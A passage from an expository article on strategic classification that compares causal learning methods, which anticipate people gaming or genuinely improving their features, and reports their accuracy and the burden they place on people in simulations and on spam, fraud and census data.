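In one simulation, four equal clusters of people lie at the points of a compass. The northern and southern clusters are qualified and the other two are not. No straight line separates the qualified clusters from the unqualified ones, and a linear rule is right 50 per cent of the time, whether it is trained in the ordinary way or to anticipate manipulation. The causal method finds a rule that gives the people in one unqualified cluster a reason to move to where they become qualified. A line can then separate the remaining unqualified cluster from the others, and accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

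To find this rule, the learner has to discover what happens to people who move into regions where it has no data. The method retrains over ten rounds, and in the early ones it favours rules that push people into unfamiliar regions. These early rules are therefore partly experiments on the people they are applied to, but without this exploration the method never finds the rule.

People can also become less qualified when they change their features in response to a classifier. In a test based on the review-spam data, Horowitz and Rosenfeld made one feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. A learner that anticipated manipulation but not changes in labels changed the labels of 7.2 per cent of users from positive to negative. Its estimated accuracy would have been 91.2 per cent, but its true accuracy was 84.0 per cent. The causal method, which anticipated both, reached 92.7 per cent.

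The causal method also did best on credit card fraud data, with 87.8 per cent accuracy, against 78.4 for anticipating manipulation alone and 66.7 for ordinary training. But users' average payoff fell from 0.25 under ordinary training to -0.16 when the learner anticipated manipulation and -0.65 under the causal method. The learner became more accurate by getting people to make burdensome changes. In both tests the researchers built the function that determined the new labels, so the results show what the method can do when labels change in this way, but not how often that happens.

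### What the learner must know about causes

Both methods need someone to sort the features first. Chen and colleagues treat any feature whose effect is unknown as manipulable. When they treated a manipulable feature as improvable in a simulation, their method's error rate rose from 20.6 to 25.3 per cent. Horowitz and Rosenfeld found that accuracy declined slowly as they mislabelled more features. With every feature mislabelled, accuracy was no worse than that of a method that anticipates only manipulation. Their learner also needs people's true labels after they respond, which a bank can't observe for applicants it rejects.

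Shrivastava and colleagues avoid such sorting by assuming that a person who changes their features gets a new label, drawn with the same probability as for someone who had those features from the start. The learner can estimate this probability from ordinary records. If there is one feature and the probability strictly increases with it, the best threshold lies between the one that ignores manipulation and the one that treats all change as gaming.

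This replaces the sorting with a strong causal assumption, under which a family that buys an attic full of books would help its child as much as one that has always owned them. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that the relation between features and outcomes stays the same when people respond to the rule, if the rule uses only causal features and these are independent of the unobserved causes. Otherwise, the relation may change.

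When the assumption holds, the gains can be large. On US census income data with simulated responses, Shrivastava and colleagues' method had an error rate of 6.4 per cent, against 19.5 per cent for a learner that treated labels as fixed, and 2,310 people improved instead of 725. On another income dataset, the two methods performed about equally. Shrivastava and colleagues recommend treating labels as fixed if the learner can't estimate the probabilities well. They prove that this rule is never less accurate in their model than the rule that ignores manipulation, but the guarantee covers only accuracy. When coaching taught the subject, thresholds of 5 and 7 were equally accurate, but nobody improved under the recommended threshold of 7.

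### The case for accuracy alone

Horowitz and Rosenfeld argue that researchers have confused the fact that labels can change with the wish that they change for the better. Any change can make predictions wrong, so a learner has to predict changes correctly before it can sensibly encourage them.

Accuracy and improvement can also conflict. In one of their examples, an unqualified cluster can move far enough to be accepted, but only half of its members would become qualified by moving. The rule that produces the most improvement gets the whole cluster to move and wrongly accepts the half who remain unqualified. The most accurate rule makes no errors, but nobody in that cluster improves. If the decision is about a loan, wrong acceptances may hurt the borrowers as well as the bank, since a loan that someone can't repay may do them lasting harm. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* leaves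 unqualified people out of its measure of social burden partly for this reason.

An objective that includes burden or improvement also needs a weight $\lambda$, and the learner can't work out from the data how many wrong decisions a given reduction in burden is worth. But the learner can avoid choosing a weight by using burden and improvement only to break ties between equally accurate rules. When coaching teaches the subject, this tie-break is enough to make the college choose a threshold of 5 over 7.
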